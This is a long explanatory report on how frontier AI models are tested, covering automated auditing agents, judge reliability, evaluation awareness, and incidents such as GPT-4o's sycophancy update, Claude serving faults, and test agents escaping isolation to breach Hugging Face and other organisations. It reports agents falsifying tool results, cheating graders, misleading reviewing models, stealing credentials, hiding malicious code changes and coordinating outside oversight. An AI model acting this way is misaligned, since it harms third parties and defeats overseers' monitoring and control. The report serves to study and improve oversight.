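Agents have a clear advantage over people in measuring a method's success rate, because each new agent can repeat an audit without already knowing the answer. The same project included a red teaming agent that found 7 of 10 faults researchers had deliberately put into test models, but a person had to review the many suspicious transcripts it produced.

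Conversation alone may not be enough to uncover a model's hidden objective, whether people or agents ask the questions. Sheshadri and colleagues ran 100 automated interrogations of their model at each stage of its training. Once they had trained it to resist questioning, it almost never revealed its objective, even when the questioning model's instructions included that objective. They found an internal pattern that was active when the model exploited the biases, but did not test whether this would help an auditor who didn't already know the objective.

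*AuditBench* (2026) provides 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, for testing auditing methods. It reports that better tools don't necessarily help, because an agent may fail to use a tool well even when the tool can point to the right answer.

*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) reports a similar exercise on sandbagging, which is when a model deliberately does worse on a test than it could. It concludes that auditing agents have severe limitations and that "detection is still best performed by humans". That judgment was reasonable in December 2025, but it was based on an exercise with ten models and one team of human auditors, and agents have improved since then.

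### Automated researchers and ten known faults

Newer evidence is more favourable to automation. Chen, Wen and Kirchner used agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 to fix faults in small, publicly available models (*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, August 2026). The ten faults included deception, flattery, hallucination and compliance with jailbreaks.

For each fault, five agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. They read earlier research, proposed training methods, tried them and shared the results. Each method was limited to about 30 minutes of training on one AI chip. The researchers scored it on three to five benchmarks by how much of the gap to a perfect score it closed. For example, a method that raised a score from 60% to 80% would close half the gap. They combined the benchmark results with a geometric mean, so a method scored zero if there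 was any benchmark it didn't improve. They also rejected methods that clearly made the model worse at mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions.

The best-scoring method for each of the ten faults also improved results on a benchmark the agents had never seen. The methods the researchers selected for further testing still worked on models up to 4.7 times larger.

To compare the agents with people, Chen and colleagues collected 30 ideas from 28 researchers, covering seven of the ten faults. The researchers averaged 2.5 years of experience in AI safety, and each had written a paper on at least one of the faults. They had up to eight hours to develop an idea. Chen and colleagues then implemented each idea and trained the model with it three times.

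The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven faults, overtaking it after an average of 6.4 hours. But the researchers submitted their ideas without seeing any results, while the agents could keep adjusting their methods. Chen and colleagues therefore treat the result "less as a direct comparison than as evidence for a division of labor", in which people choose or build the benchmarks, agents search for promising methods, and people refine them.

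The agents' score was also the highest of roughly 150 noisy measurements. If 150 methods were equally good and their scores differed only by random error, the highest score would typically be more than 2.5 standard errors too high. This makes the size of the agents' lead uncertain, although testing on a benchmark they had not seen is a good check that their methods did something useful.

Each agent cost roughly $4 per hour for use of the model, compared to $150 per hour for a researcher. The difference for a whole project is smaller. Five agents running for 48 hours would cost about $960, while eight hours of one researcher's time cost $1,200. The agents' figure excludes the cost of the AI chips and of building the system.

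Chen and colleagues gave agents a researcher's idea at the start of 30 runs and no idea at the start of 30 others, and the two groups reached similar scores. This suggests that a researcher's starting idea adds little when the goal is clear and an agent can test many methods quickly. It doesn't show that human research was useless to the agents, because they had all already read the same survey of published research.

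People did not have a clear advantage in novelty. A model scored the novelty of the agents' winning methods at 39 out of 100 for flattery and 42 for power seeking, compared with 36 and 41 for the human ideas. When the researchers accepted only methods that the model considered novel enough, the agents' winning methods scored 64 and 66. In Petri tests, the more novel method did much better on power seeking but worse on flattery. These scores are weak evidence of novelty because models can overestimate it, as Claude Mythos 5.2 did.

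### Graders and their blind spots

In early trials with Petri, Anthropic had the same judge score the same transcripts twice. The two sets of scores typically correlated at 0.75 to 0.85, where 1 would mean that the judge ranked the transcripts identically both times. Scores this consistent can help people decide which transcripts to read, but a single score is a poor basis for deciding whether a particular conversation was safe.

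Averaging several scores reduces random error but not bias. Anthropic found that GPT-5, used as a judge, gave three OpenAI models lower scores for misaligned behaviour than other judges did. Its ratings of other developers' models were closer to the other judges'. This is only slight evidence of favouritism, but a good reason to use judges from more than one developer.

Using several judges helps less if they tend to miss the same faults. Two judges that each miss 10% of faults will both miss only 1% if their errors are independent, but the full 10% if they miss exactly the same ones. A judge may also share a weakness with the model it grades. For example, if both have learned the same false claim about a drug, the judge will mark the wrong answer as correct.

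The model playing the user can also fail. When Gemini 2.5 Pro acted as auditor in the 2025 tests, it confused itself with the model under test in about 10% of conversations and made at least one badly formatted tool request in about 30%. Developers have since replaced these models, so newer auditors may make fewer such errors. A person still has to check the conversations, because the judge scores broken ones too.

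### Work that people struggle to judge

People are not always better graders than models. OpenAI warned in 2024 that as models become more capable, people need to know more to judge whether an answer is dangerous.

Long records cause similar problems. Chen and colleagues wanted to know whether their agents had cheated, but the agents' records were too long to read at once. They used software to find suspicious records and had Claude Opus 4.8 review each one in full. This confirmed cheating in 39 of 1,601 cases, or 2.4%. In most of the 39, the agent resubmitted the same model to try to get a higher score by chance. In eight, the agent tried to mislead the reviewing model about a plan that broke the rules.

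None of the methods that Chen and colleagues reported came from these attempts. However, the 2.4% includes only the cheating that the monitoring caught, so the true rate could be higher. The reviewing model also powered the agents.

*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that this could become a serious problem even if no agent tries to deceive anyone. Because much alignment research has no clear right answer, agents could produce convincing work with systematic errors that neither people nor other agents notice. A developer could then become confident that a dangerous model was safe. The argument doesn't show how likely this is, and it applies less to faults that a good benchmark can measure, which is why Chen and colleagues chose such faults.

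### Models that recognise a test

Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, is a problem for both human and automated testing. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) distinguishes clues in the task itself, such as being given unusual power, from avoidable clues in the surroundings, such as a tool that gives inconsistent results. Human testers can write more natural messages than automated ones, but they give a model the same clue if they offer it the same suspicious opportunity to misbehave.

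Automated auditors have often been poor at imitating users. Anthropic found that the auditor in the original Petri used the word "curious" 233 times as often as people did in human conversations and asked 5.8 times as many questions per message. Some simulated messages also had dates from before the tested model's training ended, so a model could have worked out that the conversation wasn't live.

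For the January 2026 version, Anthropic's staff rewrote unrealistic scenarios and added a classifier that makes the auditor revise implausible messages. On Claude models, the rewritten scenarios reduced evaluation awareness by a median of 21.7%, the classifier by 37.2%, and both together by 47.3%. These are relative reductions, so with both changes, a model that had mentioned being tested in 40% of conversations would still do so in about 21%. Anthropic measured only the awareness that models expressed. It expected unspoken awareness to fall too, but had no firm evidence of how much.

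The changes also made opportunities for drastic action less obvious. Several models took fewer drastic actions on their own initiative, but when staff read the transcripts, they found that some models had missed the opportunity. Someone who saw only the lower score might have concluded that the models had become safer.

In March 2026, Anthropic tested realism more directly by having Claude Sonnet 4.5 choose the more realistic of two coding transcripts, one from an audit and one from real use. It chose the audit in 4.6% of comparisons, and in 32.8% when the auditor had access to real code, tools and instructions. The figure would have been about 50% if the two kinds of transcript were indistinguishable. Petri now has an add-on, Dish, that runs tests with the software and instructions a model would have in real use.

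More realistic tests can still be inconsistent. *Improving Petri scheming audits with environment blueprints* points out that the auditor normally makes up different scenario details on each run. If a model misbehaves in one run but not the next, a tester can't easily tell whether the difference came from the model or the scenario.

### The work that remains for people

Automated researchers need a measure they can try to improve, and new or rare faults often don't have one. Chen and colleagues list this as a limitation of their approach. Somebody first has to recognise that a model is doing something unexpected and wrong, as testers did when GPT-4o imitated users' voices. Software can help by flagging unusual conversations, but people still need to work out what the fault is and how to measure it.

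People also write and revise the scenarios. In 2025, Anthropic found that models were good at producing variations of a scenario but poor at inventing realistic ones from scratch. In January 2026 it still advised researchers to brainstorm widely, drawing on real incidents and conversations with colleagues, then test their drafts on a few models and read the results. Agents may need less of this help now, but the August 2026 study doesn't show this, because it tested whether they needed help with a different task, fixing known faults.

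People still need to check automated graders, especially when researchers extend a test to a new subject. The researchers may then have to write new scoring criteria, as Anthropic recommends for Petri, and in specialist subjects they need expert reviewers such as SecureBio's virologists.

Some of the remaining decisions are about values. When a model reports its employer to the authorities, a judge model can record the report, but reasonable people may disagree about whether the model should have made it. Anthropic considers such reporting generally inappropriate for current AI systems, because they often have limited information and misunderstand it. That view could change as models improve, and people would then have to decide whether a conversation that used to fail should now pass.

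## How has testing failed?

People sometimes misjudge which test results to trust and which warnings to act on. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that some of its testers had doubts about. That summer, faults in the software that runs Claude made some answers worse for weeks before Anthropic found the causes. In July 2026 testing itself caused harm when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems during an evaluation. Most of the evidence about these failures comes from the developers' own accounts.

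### The GPT-4o update that flattered users

According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), staff tried several changes to GPT-4o's training separately, found that each seemed to help, and combined them in the update. One change added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT. Users sometimes prefer answers that agree with them, and OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. Testing each change separately could not have revealed an effect of combining them.

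The combined model did well in OpenAI's evaluations and in an A/B test, a trial with a small number of users. But in spot checks, some experienced staff said its behaviour felt slightly off. None of them named flattery as the problem, and some were more concerned about the model's tone and style. OpenAI had people researching related subjects, such as emotional reliance on chatbots, but their work was not yet part of the release process. The safety tests that could block a release mostly checked for direct harm by malicious users.

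OpenAI therefore had to choose between good numbers and a few experts' vague unease. It chose the numbers.

| Date in 2025 | What happened |
|---|---|
| Thursday 24 April | OpenAI starts giving the update to ChatGPT users |
| Friday 25 April | All users have it |
| Sunday 27 April | Staff conclude that the model is not behaving as it should, and late that night change its standing instructions to reduce the flattery |
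| Monday 28 April | OpenAI starts returning users to the previous version, which takes about 24 hours |
| Friday 2 May | OpenAI publishes its detailed explanation |

Besides complimenting users, the model encouraged their doubts and anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI's first, shorter explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, put the number of weekly ChatGPT users at about 500 million. OpenAI later acknowledged that it had not focused enough on how many of them wanted deeply personal advice.

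The A/B test was a poor check for this fault because it measured what users liked, as the new reward did. A larger trial would have made OpenAI more certain that users liked the new version, but would not have shown why.

OpenAI promised to treat hallucination, deception, unreliability and personality problems as possible reasons to block a release, even if the only evidence is testers' impressions and the user trials look good. It began adding flattery tests to its release process, and planned to let some volunteers try certain models early and to publish the known limitations of small updates as well as large ones. Willison (2025), a software developer, had called OpenAI's first explanation "relatively thin", but compared the second to a good report on a service outage.

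These changes are sensible, but OpenAI did not disclose how often its testers had felt uneasy about updates that turned out to be fine, so it is hard to judge how much weight their unease deserves. If, for example, one in ten of the updates they doubted had a serious fault, blocking every doubtful update would stop nine good ones for each bad one. A short delay to investigate would be much less disruptive. Testing with paired prompts might take a day, although someone would first have to suspect flattery. OpenAI's staff had reason to suspect it, since they had been discussing the risk of flattery in GPT-4o for some time and the company's Model Spec already discouraged it.

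### The faults that made Claude worse

A model can pass its tests and get worse later without anyone retraining it, because its answers also depend on the servers and software that run it. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes three simultaneous faults in those systems that made the company's models give worse answers in August and early September 2025.

From 5 August, the first fault sent some short requests to servers meant for an upcoming version of Claude Sonnet 4 that could read up to a million tokens at a time. On 29 August, a routine change in how Anthropic spread work across its servers misrouted many more requests. A user's follow-up messages tended to go to the same server as the first, so some people had a long run of worse answers while others noticed nothing.

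The second fault came from a wrong setting on servers that used Google's chips. It occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that made no sense in context. An answer to an English question might have a Thai word in the middle, and code sometimes contained obvious errors.

The third fault also affected the step in which the software picks the next token from the most likely ones. In December 2024, Anthropic found that the most likely token was sometimes dropped, and added a temporary workaround. Engineers later traced the problem to two parts of the calculation that used different levels of numerical precision and so could give different results for which token was most likely. In late August 2025 they corrected the precision and removed the workaround. But the workaround had also been hiding another fault, in a fast, approximate method for finding the most likely tokens, which sometimes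 gave completely wrong results, though only with certain models and numbers of simultaneous requests.

| Fault | Models affected | Share of requests affected | Dates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong servers | Sonnet 4 | 0.8% at first, 16% in the worst hour (31 August) | From 5 August; Anthropic began installing the fix on 4 September |
| Nonsensical tokens | Opus 4.1, Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 | Not published | 25 August to 2 September |
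| Wrong choice of likely tokens | Haiku 3.5, and possibly Opus 3 and some of Sonnet 4 | Not published | From late August; Anthropic reversed the change for Haiku on 4 September and for Opus 3 on 12 September |

The table shows the share of requests affected, but the share of people affected could be much larger. About 30% of the people who used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, during the routing fault had at least one message sent to the wrong kind of server. Customers who reached Claude through other companies were much less likely to be affected. At its worst, the fault affected 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests on Amazon's service and less than 0.0004% on Google's.

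Users started complaining in early August, but Anthropic at first could not tell these complaints from the usual ones. It opened an investigation late in the month. Its evaluations had not shown the decline, partly because Claude often recovers from a single mistake. For example, a coding agent that writes a faulty line may see the error message and fix the line, so the final score doesn't change.

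The evaluations were also too noisy to detect a fault this rare. As an invented example, suppose Claude completes 80% of tasks normally but only 40% when a request goes to the wrong server. If 0.8% of requests were affected, its overall success rate would fall to about 79.7%. Anthropic would need about 250,000 tasks before the change and as many after it for an 80% chance of detecting that fall. If 16% of requests were affected, the rate would fall to 73.6%, and about 700 tasks in each group would be enough. Both calculations assume that test requests travel through the same system as users' requests. If they went straight to a correctly configured server, the evaluation would miss the fault no matter how many tasks it contained.

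Privacy rules made the faults harder to diagnose because they limited engineers' access to conversations that users had not submitted as feedback. The third fault was especially hard to reproduce. The same prompt could work once and fail the next time, and turning on debugging tools could change the result.

Anthropic promised to run quality evaluations continuously on the systems that serve the public, and to write evaluations that more reliably distinguish a working installation from a broken one. It added a simple check for unexpected characters, which suits the fault well because a program can detect Thai letters in replies to English questions without judging their quality. Anthropic also wanted better tools for investigating users' reports without reading private conversations.

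A similar problem occurred the following spring. *Anthropic's April 23 Postmortem* (ice-ice-bear, 2026), a summary on a personal blog, attributes about a month of complaints about Claude Code to three changes in the product around the model. Anthropic changed default settings without telling users, introduced an error in how the product stored and reused earlier work, and added a line to the system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives before the user's message) that lowered an evaluation score by 3%. The faults also affected two related products, but not customers who sent requests directly to the model. In a statement quoted by Fortune (2026), Anthropic said that it had fully documented and fixed the causes, and rejected the charge that it had not been open with users.

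Tests of the model alone would have missed all three of the 2026 faults. The new line in the system prompt should have been the easiest to catch, because a regression suite that used the product's real instructions could have compared scores with and without it. Any safeguards Anthropic had added since September 2025 did not prevent another month of complaints, which suggests that developers need to test every layer that can change, including product settings that seem minor.

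### The break-in at Hugging Face

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes a test called ExploitGym, in which an agent has to attack software and retrieve a hidden piece of data to prove it succeeded. OpenAI ran the agents on isolated virtual computers that were supposed to have no access to the internet or to other agents. As is usual in capability tests, it left off many of the safeguards it gives customers. The agents got past the isolation, communicated with each other, and looked for help with the test on other companies' systems.

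According to OpenAI's technical report, they ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories. They also gained administrator access to part of OpenAI's research systems. OpenAI reports no effect on its customers' data.

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 12 May | During training, an agent leaves a note asking other agents for a missing file |
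| Late May | An OpenAI team sees an agent using the improvised message board, and some forbidden internet access |
| 27 June | Monitoring software raises an alert. Responders trace it to an ExploitGym run, and the staff on call advise that it does not have to stop |
| 4–5 July | The agents' activity brings down a shared service, and OpenAI opens a security incident |
| 7 July | Hacking evaluations resume after repairs |
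| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face's systems |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the attack without knowing who was behind it |
| 19–20 July | An alert about OpenAI's own systems leads staff to stop the test and discover the connection |
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses its role |

Hugging Face noticed the attack before OpenAI did. It reported the intrusion to law enforcement (The Record, *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*) and reconstructed more than 17,000 recorded events (Axios, *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models*, 2026). OpenAI got in touch on 17 July, but only as a customer asking whether its own data was safe. Its staff linked the agents to the attack three days later, when they found Hugging Face passwords and keys among files the agents had left behind.

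Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) emphasises that OpenAI had already had several chances to prevent the attack. The responders on 27 June knew that agents were using a shared service as a message board, but the leaders who handled the outage eight days later did not know about the board or understand its importance. They had the weakness repaired, which happened to erase the board, but the agents that started work on 7 July had the same kind of tasks and found other ways to communicate. OpenAI had treated the outage as a security hole to close, but it was also evidence of what these models would try when they got stuck.

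Many of the agents were stuck because the test contained tasks that may be impossible. Of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model. These made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that came up on the message board, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up as one that an OpenAI model had solved. Agents that could spend more effort on reasoning were also more likely to join in.

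Some agents concluded that the attack was unethical and left. One hesitated to run code on a real company's system, then went ahead after another agent posted "GO", which the hesitant agent took as authorization. OpenAI trains its models to work in teams when they have a tool for it, and it thinks this training led the agents to cooperate when they shouldn't have.

### What the outside investigators could establish

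OpenAI invited two METR staff members and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit, to examine the agents' behaviour. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) report in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that they spent six days at OpenAI. They had planned to stay two days at the end of July, but OpenAI invited them back for two more visits in August and supplied more data. For the first two visits, they had about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. They did not receive a set covering nearly all the agents on the main message board until the third visit, for a total of about 1,300 transcripts. METR took no payment, though the team used about $400,000 of free access to OpenAI's models.

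They found that roughly 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had taken part in the attack. A few agents coordinated hundreds of others. Some agents volunteered for experiments that would probably make them fail their own tasks, to get information for the rest.

OpenAI says a primary reason for the attack was to search for solutions online. The investigators, Wijk and colleagues, found that the agents worked out within hours how to produce the flags, and attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the test was scored. The agents had read a published description of ExploitGym and concluded that the scorer would check whether they had obtained the flag in the intended way. OpenAI's version had no such check, so they could have passed days earlier by submitting the flag. If the investigators are right, hiding the answers better would not have removed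 the agents' reason for the attack.

The missing check also casts doubt on the scores. According to Wijk and colleagues, ExploitGym's creators estimate that roughly 30–40% of the targets, or about 270 to 360 tasks, are impossible to attack in the intended way. Yet OpenAI's models had failed to solve only 198 tasks, fewer than the estimated number of impossible ones. The estimate could be too high, but models may also have passed some impossible tasks by cheating, in which case the scores would overstate the ability the test was meant to measure.

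There was too much evidence for three people to read. Many transcripts ran to several million tokens. Even at an average of one million, 1,300 transcripts would contain close to a billion words, which would take one person more than 30 working years to read at 15,000 words an hour. The investigators therefore had agents based on GPT-5.6 Sol search the transcripts, and these agents wrote well over a thousand pages of analysis.

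Wijk and colleagues had serious doubts about that analysis. One agent missed a large amount of data when it prepared a chart, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. The agents also tended to adopt the point of view of whichever agent they were reading about. In one transcript, an agent used stolen credentials to submit a malicious change to private Hugging Face code and gave the change a harmless description. The agent that summarised this did not make clear that the behaviour was deceptive. Wijk and colleagues thought that a reasonable human researcher with enough time would have avoided most of these mistakes.

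Another reason for caution was that GPT-5.6 Sol had taken part in the attack, accounting for about 5% of the agents involved. The investigators noticed no deliberate lies in its analysis but were not confident that they would have detected them. Greenblatt, quoted by Mother Jones, described the agents' work as often "missing key details, wrong, overconfident, or really hard to understand".

Some of the findings do not depend much on the agents' judgement. To check whether the data were complete, the investigators took 100 random messages and looked for the action that had produced each one. They estimated that the agents in their transcripts accounted for well over 95% of the relevant messages. The size of the attack and the fact that agents coordinated it are therefore well supported. It is less certain why individual agents joined, because the investigators often had to rely on summaries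 they could not fully check.

Even the original records were not entirely reliable. At least 96 transcripts, about 7%, showed a tool result that an agent had falsified. The examples the investigators found were all small experiments in which the agents were trying to deceive an automated scorer they imagined. OpenAI reports that none of the tampering it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors use. Both statements could be true if those logs are separate from the transcripts the investigators received. Testers who compare an agent's claims with the record of its actions need to keep that record where the agent can't change it.

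The terms of the investigation left out some of the most important questions. OpenAI set the dates covered, which excluded most of the warnings in May and June, and the investigators agreed not to assess the safeguards or OpenAI's response. They could not run the main model because OpenAI had cut off access to it after the incident. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from their report, although they stated that they had disclosed every removal important to their conclusions. They acknowledged that they did not want to discourage companies from inviting outsiders in future, and that this had influenced some of their wording.

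Critics wanted much more independence. A commenter on the LessWrong version of the report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning*, compared the terms unfavourably with the access that US transport accident investigators get. Mother Jones, whose parent company is suing OpenAI, argued that six days, with so much delegated to AI, was not enough for a complete study. That is fair, and the investigators would probably agree. But the visits took place while OpenAI's engineers were still working out what had happened, and without the outsiders the public would have had only OpenAI's explanation of the motive.

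### What OpenAI changed in its tests

OpenAI banned ExploitGym from its systems on 20 July and shut down the research model. It then began moving risky tests onto more strongly isolated virtual computers, with separate controls on the surrounding network, so that an agent that gets past one barrier still faces another. Isolation had depended too much on one shared service that the agents had to use to install software.

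OpenAI already had software that monitored the reasoning of many models in training and of most of its staff's coding agents, but it had not applied it to the evaluations in question. It now also requires such monitoring for all reinforcement learning training and all evaluations in which a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools. A severe alert pages staff at any hour. If they can't confirm within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm, they are expected to pause the activity.

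OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring would have paged the security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. This is plausible but probably optimistic, because OpenAI improved the monitoring after studying this incident. An alert would also have achieved little without the new rule on pausing, since staff received one on 27 June and let the test continue.

OpenAI is also clarifying who may stop a run and who must approve its restart, and it is training models to report a broken task and stop. In another experiment after the incident, it gave agents the instructions and surrounding software that ChatGPT uses, and their tendency to attack systems outside the test fell by a factor of more than 100. Testers who want to measure hacking ability have to switch off filters that block hacking, but they may be able to keep instructions that tell agents to stay within the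 test, as long as those instructions don't also make the agents try less hard at the permitted task.

### Breaches during Anthropic's tests

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Claude models reached the internet from, or while using, another company's test environment, and gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations. The models were Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Mythos 5 and an internal research model.

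Someone had configured these models' tests wrongly, so unlike OpenAI's agents, the models did not have to defeat the isolation to reach real systems. They were playing capture-the-flag, a hacking exercise with invented targets, and at first mistook the real systems for part of the game. Paganini (2026) notes in *Anthropic Finds Claude Breached Real Companies During Security Evaluations* that each model behaved differently once there was evidence that its target was real.

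The earliest incident dated from April, according to Mexico Business News' *Anthropic Reveals Claude Breached Three Companies*. Anthropic began its review on 23 July and suspended all hacking evaluations that day. It had identified the three incidents by 24 July and notified the organisations on 27 July. State of AI's *Anthropic Says Claude Models Breached Three Organizations During Cybersecurity Tests* (2026) reports that two of the three organisations had not noticed anything.

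Anthropic had evidence of the breaches for about three months before it looked for them, and it then found them within two days. The review covered 141,006 test runs. If each of the three incidents was confined to a single run, only about one run in 47,000 contained a breach, and someone who read 1,000 runs at random would have had about a 2% chance of seeing one. Anthropic found the breaches because it searched specifically for signs of internet access, as PBS's *Anthropic says its AI models hacked 3 organizations during testing* (2026) describes, and it could have run the same search in April.

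Anthropic accepted responsibility for the fixes, although another company was involved in the tests. The OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026), an AI-generated entry in an incident database, lists a temporary halt in training, stricter security and a reorganisation among the results.

METR documented dozens of incidents of agent misbehaviour across all the major AI companies, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. METR wants companies to log such incidents systematically and have independent researchers investigate the worst, or at least review the companies' own investigations. Until they do, a company may report no breaches either because its tests are safer than its competitors' or because it hasn't searched its records.

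### Would more testers have helped?

| Failure | First to notice | Time before the developer acted | What was most clearly missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o's flattery | Some of OpenAI's testers, though they did not identify it | 3 days after release | A test for flattery, and authority for testers to delay a release |
| Claude's infrastructure faults | Users | About three weeks from the first fault to an investigation | Sensitive monitoring of the public service |
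| The Hugging Face break-in | Hugging Face | 8 days from the start of the break-in, and 22 from the June alert | Containment, and a rule for stopping the test |
| Breaches in Anthropic's tests | Anthropic, or possibly one of the organisations | About three months | A check that the test environment was closed |

More testers before release could not have found Claude's infrastructure faults, because the faults did not exist yet. Testers using the public service in August might have encountered them. While 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests were going to the wrong server, someone who sent 50 separate requests had about a 33% chance of getting at least one answer from the wrong server. They would then have had to recognise one rather weak answer as a sign of a broken server. Anthropic already had plenty of users reporting weak answers, but it lacked a way to connect their reports to particular servers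 and recent changes.

GPT-4o is the strongest argument for using more testers, provided that they had different instructions. A hundred more people using the model freely might only have produced more reports that it felt slightly off. One person assigned to look for flattery would have had a good chance of finding it, and OpenAI would have found a specific result harder to dismiss. The tester would still have needed someone who could delay the release, because OpenAI did not yet treat a model's personality as a reason to block a release.

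In the Hugging Face case, it would have helped to examine the 198 tasks that no model had solved before starting the test. People could not have just deleted them all, because impossible tasks can be hard to tell from very hard ones, and a dangerous new ability would first appear on the very hard ones. OpenAI could have kept the tasks and given agents credit for stopping and explaining why they were stuck, which is close to what it now tries to teach its models.

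Once the agents were running, a fast response mattered more than the number of people watching. On Saturday 11 July, the agents went from first obtaining confidential data from Hugging Face's servers to running commands on them in about eleven and a half hours. A manager who reviewed the alerts on Monday morning would have been much too late. Staff on duty that weekend could have stopped the attack if they had received an alert and clear authority to act on it. Containment is still a better first defence because it doesn't depend on someone making the right decision in time.

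Catching the misconfiguration in Anthropic's tests would have taken even less judgement. Before each run, a program could try to reach an outside address from inside the test environment and cancel the run if it got through. That check would not have protected Hugging Face, because OpenAI's agents escaped their test environment after the test had begun.

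## What access and time do outside evaluators get?

The investigators of the Hugging Face breach had six days to examine only the records OpenAI gave them. Outside evaluators usually face limits like these, because the developer decides which version of a model they receive, how long they have it and what they may publish. Until late 2026, evaluators mostly tested models and saw little of the companies that made them. Anthropic and OpenAI have since agreed to take embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside a developer with access to some of its internal systems.

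### Who tests, and which versions they receive

Two government bodies test frontier models alongside private evaluators. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is part of NIST, the US standards agency, and the AI Security Institute (AISI) is part of the British government. Both were originally called the AI Safety Institute. In 2024 OpenAI promised CAISI early access to its next frontier model to help improve evaluation methods, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI gives US government early access to new frontier AI models*. CAISI later looked for security weaknesses in ChatGPT Agent, and AISI measured how much better agents became at hacking when they could use more tokens.

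The Future of Life Institute (2025), a nonprofit, surveyed AI companies about their safety practices. In its reply, OpenAI named both institutes among its outside testers, along with METR, Apollo Research and Pattern Labs. Apollo specialises in testing for scheming, which is when a model secretly works against the people in charge of it. OpenAI said outside testers had received early checkpoints of its reasoning model o3 as well as the final candidates for release.

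These evaluators choose their own methods but concentrate on a few dangers. For GPT-5, OpenAI arranged outside tests of how long the model could work alone, whether it deceived people or undermined their oversight, whether its plans for laboratory work were feasible, and how well it could attack computer systems. Apollo Research tested GPT-5.6 Sol for strategic deception, scheming and sabotage, and compared it with pre-release checkpoints and other recent OpenAI models, according to its *Scheming research*.

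Outside evaluators need more than early access. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), whose evaluation team later became METR, tested GPT-4 before its release. *Clarifying METR's auditing role* quotes ARC's warning that it could not reliably judge the released model's most dangerous abilities without testing the final version. ARC also wanted to do its own fine-tuning, extra training that can bring out abilities a model doesn't normally show. At that time, METR had only informal arrangements with developers.

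METR now does other work besides testing models, such as reviewing developers' risk reports. For its 2025 review of Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, Anthropic gave it both redacted and unredacted drafts (METR, *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, 2025). With both drafts, a reviewer can tell whether the redactions hide anything that would change a reader's mind. But METR's reviewers had to assume that Anthropic was answering many of their questions in good faith, and they did not think their methods would work against a developer that tried to mislead them.

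METR has also assessed whole companies. In early 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave it access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw chains of thought, and to unpublished information about how they used and monitored AI internally. According to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), METR wrote a private report for each company, and the companies then decided which of their non-public information could appear in the public report.

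### How much time they have

METR complained in April 2025 that it had less time to test o3 and a smaller model, o4-mini, than it had for the earlier o1. It thought the models could have scored higher if it had been able to work more on drawing out their best performance. TechCrunch's *OpenAI partner says it had relatively little time* reports that OpenAI denied compromising on safety.

Too little time usually makes a model look safer than it is in a test of dangerous abilities. Evaluators need time to find good instructions and tools for the model, and to read failed attempts to check whether the software around the model caused the failure. Too little computing power has a similar effect, as AISI's hacking test with different token limits showed.

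The published figures for evaluators' time measure different things. Some are working hours, others are the length of a visit, and in one case the only known figure is the time between the evaluators receiving the model and its release.

| Outside assessment | Time and staff |
|---|---|
| o3 and o4-mini, METR, April 2025 | "Relatively little" time compared with o1 |
| GPT-5, all external testers, August 2025 | Over 9,000 hours among more than 400 people |
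| Anthropic's monitoring of its internal agents, METR, published March 2026 | Three weeks, one person |
| Hugging Face breach, METR and Redwood, July and August 2026 | Six days at OpenAI, three people |
| OpenAI's monitoring of its internal agents, METR and Redwood, published October 2026 | Three weeks, two people |
| GPT-6.2 Astra, SecureBio, October and November 2026 | Between 17 and 47 days from receiving the model to its release |
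| OpenAI's alignment evaluations, Transluce, from December 2026 | Six weeks planned |
| Covert misbehaviour by OpenAI's models, Apollo | Four months planned, six people |

The GPT-5 total is large, but it doesn't show whether testers had two weeks or two months. If a laboratory experiment takes a month, adding more biologists can't make up for a late start. SecureBio also had less time with the replacement version than the range given for it suggests, because OpenAI replaced the version with the DNA-screening fault during that period.

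According to METR, the three-week tests of both companies' monitoring were long enough to find new vulnerabilities. But finding none would have been weak evidence that the monitoring was sound, because one or two people can try only a small share of the ways an agent might avoid detection.

METR published a summary of its pre-release evaluation of Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September 2026, the day Anthropic launched the model. This gave customers an outside opinion when deciding whether to use it. But an evaluation that ends at the launch leaves the developer little time to act on any problems found.

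### The case for testing during training

METR and Apollo argue that even a thorough test of the finished model comes too late. METR made this argument in January 2025 in "AI models can be dangerous before public deployment". Apollo has called for outside assessments of training runs.

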